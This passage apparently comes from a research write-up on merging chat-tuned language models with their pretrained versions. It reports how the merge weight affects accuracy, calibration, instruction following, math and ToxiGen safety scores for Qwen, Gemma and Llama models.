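| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 32.8 | 0.04 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 43.1 | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy changed little in the small models, but calibration became much worse in all of them. Gemma-3-4B had a calibration error of 0.64 and an accuracy of 30%, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. DPO could contribute to this kind of overconfidence, since it greatly widened the gaps between answers in Rahman and colleagues' medical model while barely changing its accuracy.

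The next table shows how merging affected two of the Gemma models. MATH here includes only the hardest problems, and all scores except the calibration error are percentages.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chat model | 29.8 | 0.64 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| 4B, merged with λ = 0.6 | 30.2 | 0.33 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| 12B, chat model | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
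| 12B, merged with λ = 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.31 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 12B, merged with λ = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |

At λ = 0.6, the 4B model roughly halved its calibration error but lost nearly half its IFEval score, and its gain on MMLU-Pro was within the noise. A light merge worked better for the 12B model, which gained 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0.9 and lost about a point or less on the other two tests. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12B and 27B models beat the chat models by more than four points, but the gains were marginal for the smaller models that a remedy would need to help.

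Results were more encouraging for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 51.0% on BIG-Bench Hard at λ = 0.9, compared with 50.7% for the chat model. Its calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.074.

Merging takes very little compute and doesn't need a graphics processor, but choosing λ requires testing the merged models. Picking the best of nine merges on the same benchmark used to report the results also inflates small gains.

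Even a light merge can make a model much less safe. On ToxiGen, where a higher score means safer text, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.8, while the merge that was 90% chat model scored 58.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that no merged model was less safe than the pretrained one, but all nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.

Merging with the checkpoint from just before DPO might preserve more of what SFT taught, including how to follow instructions. Thede and colleagues tried something closer to this when they blended a DPO model with its instruction-tuned starting point, but less forgetting came with a smaller gain on legal questions.
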